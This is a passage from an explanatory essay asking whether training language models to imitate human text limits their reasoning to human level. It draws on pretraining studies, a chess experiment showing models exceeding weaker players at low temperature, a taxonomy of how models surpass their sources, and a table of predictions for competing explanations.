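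Ruan and colleagues come closer to ruling it out. After a small amount of initial help, their model wrote the missing steps itself, trained on the result and repeated the process. It improved over at least three rounds, and improved more when it could choose among several drafts. Procedural data avoids the problem altogether because it comes from simple algorithms rather than a person or another model. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that specific types of procedural data improve specific algorithmic skills, though these skills are much narrower than solving competition problems.

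It may also matter when a model first trains on written steps. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. The baseline was trained without special reasoning data, while questions with worked answers made up 20% of the other models' training text. Immediately after pretraining, the model with the largest and most varied reasoning data led the baseline by 28.4% in mathematics and 9% in code. After all the models were post-trained, those with early reasoning data led by an average of 19% on the hardest benchmarks. Giving the baseline more fine-tuning didn't close the gap.

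Akter and colleagues conclude that later fine-tuning can't fully make up for what pretraining leaves out. Here too, stronger models wrote some of the worked answers. Mathematics made up more than half of the largest reasoning dataset, so the tests resembled the extra data. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) instead adds the steps at an intermediate stage, by having a teacher model insert thoughts into pretraining text without changing the original words.

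In the pretraining experiments, the models still learned by predicting the next token, and they reasoned better because they had better text to imitate. The results are evidence against the idea that imitation itself had reached its limit.

### Has the best text run out?

Toby Ord points out that more text may add little of use once developers have used the best writing. This would be another limit, but it differs from a ceiling at human level because it could occur at any level of ability.

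Adding a lot of low-value text might also improve recall of rare facts but do little for reasoning. A long discussion thread may mention the year a local bridge opened, which is new to the model, but any arithmetic in it will probably follow methods the model has already learned. Whether this happened with GPT-4.5 depends on what its extra text contained, which OpenAI has not described in detail.

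An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that developers can still get more out of good text they have already used. They limited two models to the same 10 billion tokens of documents and trained each on 40 billion tokens in total. Scores levelled off or rose only slowly for the model trained on the documents four times, while the model trained on each document once with added reasoning kept improving, especially in mathematics.

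### Can a model surpass the people it imitates?

Predicting human text can require more ability than writing it, even when the text has no errors. The essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of a list on the internet in which each entry shows the product of two prime numbers followed by the two primes. An author can choose 83 and 97, multiply them and write "8,051 = 83 × 97". A model that reads from left to right sees 8,051 first and must factor it to predict what follows. With large primes, this is vastly harder than the multiplication the author did.

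This refutes the idea that the objective stops rewarding gains in ability at human level. It doesn't show that training will produce ability beyond that level, since lists of this kind are rare and a model can lower its loss much more easily on other text. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, drew a related distinction in an April 2023 reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He agreed that a predictor would become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he thought we couldn't infer from the loss function alone how models do their most useful thinking before then, and they might do it largely by imitating human steps.

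Chess provides a direct test of an imitation ceiling. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games between players rated below a certain level. The training data included the moves and the result but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. Models trained on games between players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500.

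They did so only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how a model chooses among its options. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives a move a 40% probability plays it 40% of the time. Near zero, it almost always plays the move it considers most probable. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among six different blunders. A model that has learned these frequencies will almost always play the best move at low temperature, as if the players had voted. But if the other 60% had all made the same blunder, the model would almost always make it too.

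The method thus works only when players' mistakes differ enough. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the stronger players' moves being less varied, which they measured in common positions. The limit might also come partly from the models, since the two successful ones reached about the same rating despite the 300-point difference between their training sets. A small network that has to track the board from a list of moves may not play much better than that.

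Zhang and colleagues stress that their result shows errors being removed, and they don't claim that low temperature leads to new abstract reasoning. Removing errors is still enough to exceed the simple ceiling, but it helps less with a problem that no author can solve, because a vote needs some correct answers to count.

### Why facts add up more easily than reasoning

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguished three ways a model could surpass its sources. They invented a large network of facts, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and fine-tuned small language models on what the experts wrote.

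- **Removing errors.** Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and gave random wrong answers about the rest. With 100 experts, the model got over 80% right, because the experts agreed on the truth more often than on any particular mistake.
- **Choosing the right source.** Each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote more about the subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy.
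- **Combining knowledge.** Each question required two facts that no single expert knew together. The model answered 34% immediately, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

The contrast gives some support to the version with two ceilings. A model can easily know more than any author of its training text by collecting what each of them knows, but combining their knowledge is much harder. In preliminary tests, larger models did little better at it. However, 34% is higher than any simulated expert scored, so there was no strict ceiling even here. Accuracy also rose steadily as the training text included more examples of combined facts, in line with the earlier evidence on pretraining exposure.

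Reinforcement learning can take a model past human level because it rewards success instead of resemblance to human text. *Process vs. Product* gives the example of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which first learned to predict expert players' moves and was right 57% of the time. It then played thousands of games against itself and later defeated the world champion. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and eventually beat AlphaGo.

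In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord draws the same distinction between imitation and reinforcement learning, but he points out that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to train language models. By his account, it gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information to learn from per unit of compute as next-token prediction does. So an imitation ceiling, if there is one, would apply only to pretraining, but getting past it with reinforcement learning could take a lot of compute.

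### What each explanation predicts

The imitation ceiling and its rival explanations can all account for better scores after reinforcement learning, so those gains don't favour the imitation ceiling. The table therefore lists the expected results of four changes if each explanation were the main reason recall outpaces reasoning. More than one explanation can be true. The expected results differ most clearly in how much written steps help and in whether a larger base model gains more from reinforcement learning than a smaller one.

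| Explanation | More parameters | More written steps in the data | Reinforcement learning on the same base | Larger base and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation ceiling | Gains fade as each ability nears human level | Large gains if missing steps are the problem, but little progress past human level | Reasoning can pass human level | A larger base helps until it nears human level, and further gains come from reinforcement learning |
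| Storage capacity | Recall of rare facts keeps rising, with less effect on reasoning | Reasoning improves because methods take little space, while recall changes little | Reasoning and retrieval improve, but few new facts | The larger base adds facts, and reinforcement learning adds most of the reasoning |
| Serial depth | Small gains in immediate answers, and only if the model has more layers | Large gains when the model can write before answering, small ones otherwise | Large gains from longer chains of thought | Little advantage over a smaller base that can write equally long chains |
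| Training objective | Mostly facts and style, with slow gains in reasoning | Large gains, because more tokens depend on inference | Large gains, because the reward depends on the final answer | Reasoning gains come mainly from the reward, and the larger base adds mostly recall |
| Missing reasoning training | Potential for reasoning grows more than scores show | Moderate gains, as the data partly replaces later training | Large gains as existing potential becomes visible | The largest gains, with the larger base improving more than the smaller one |
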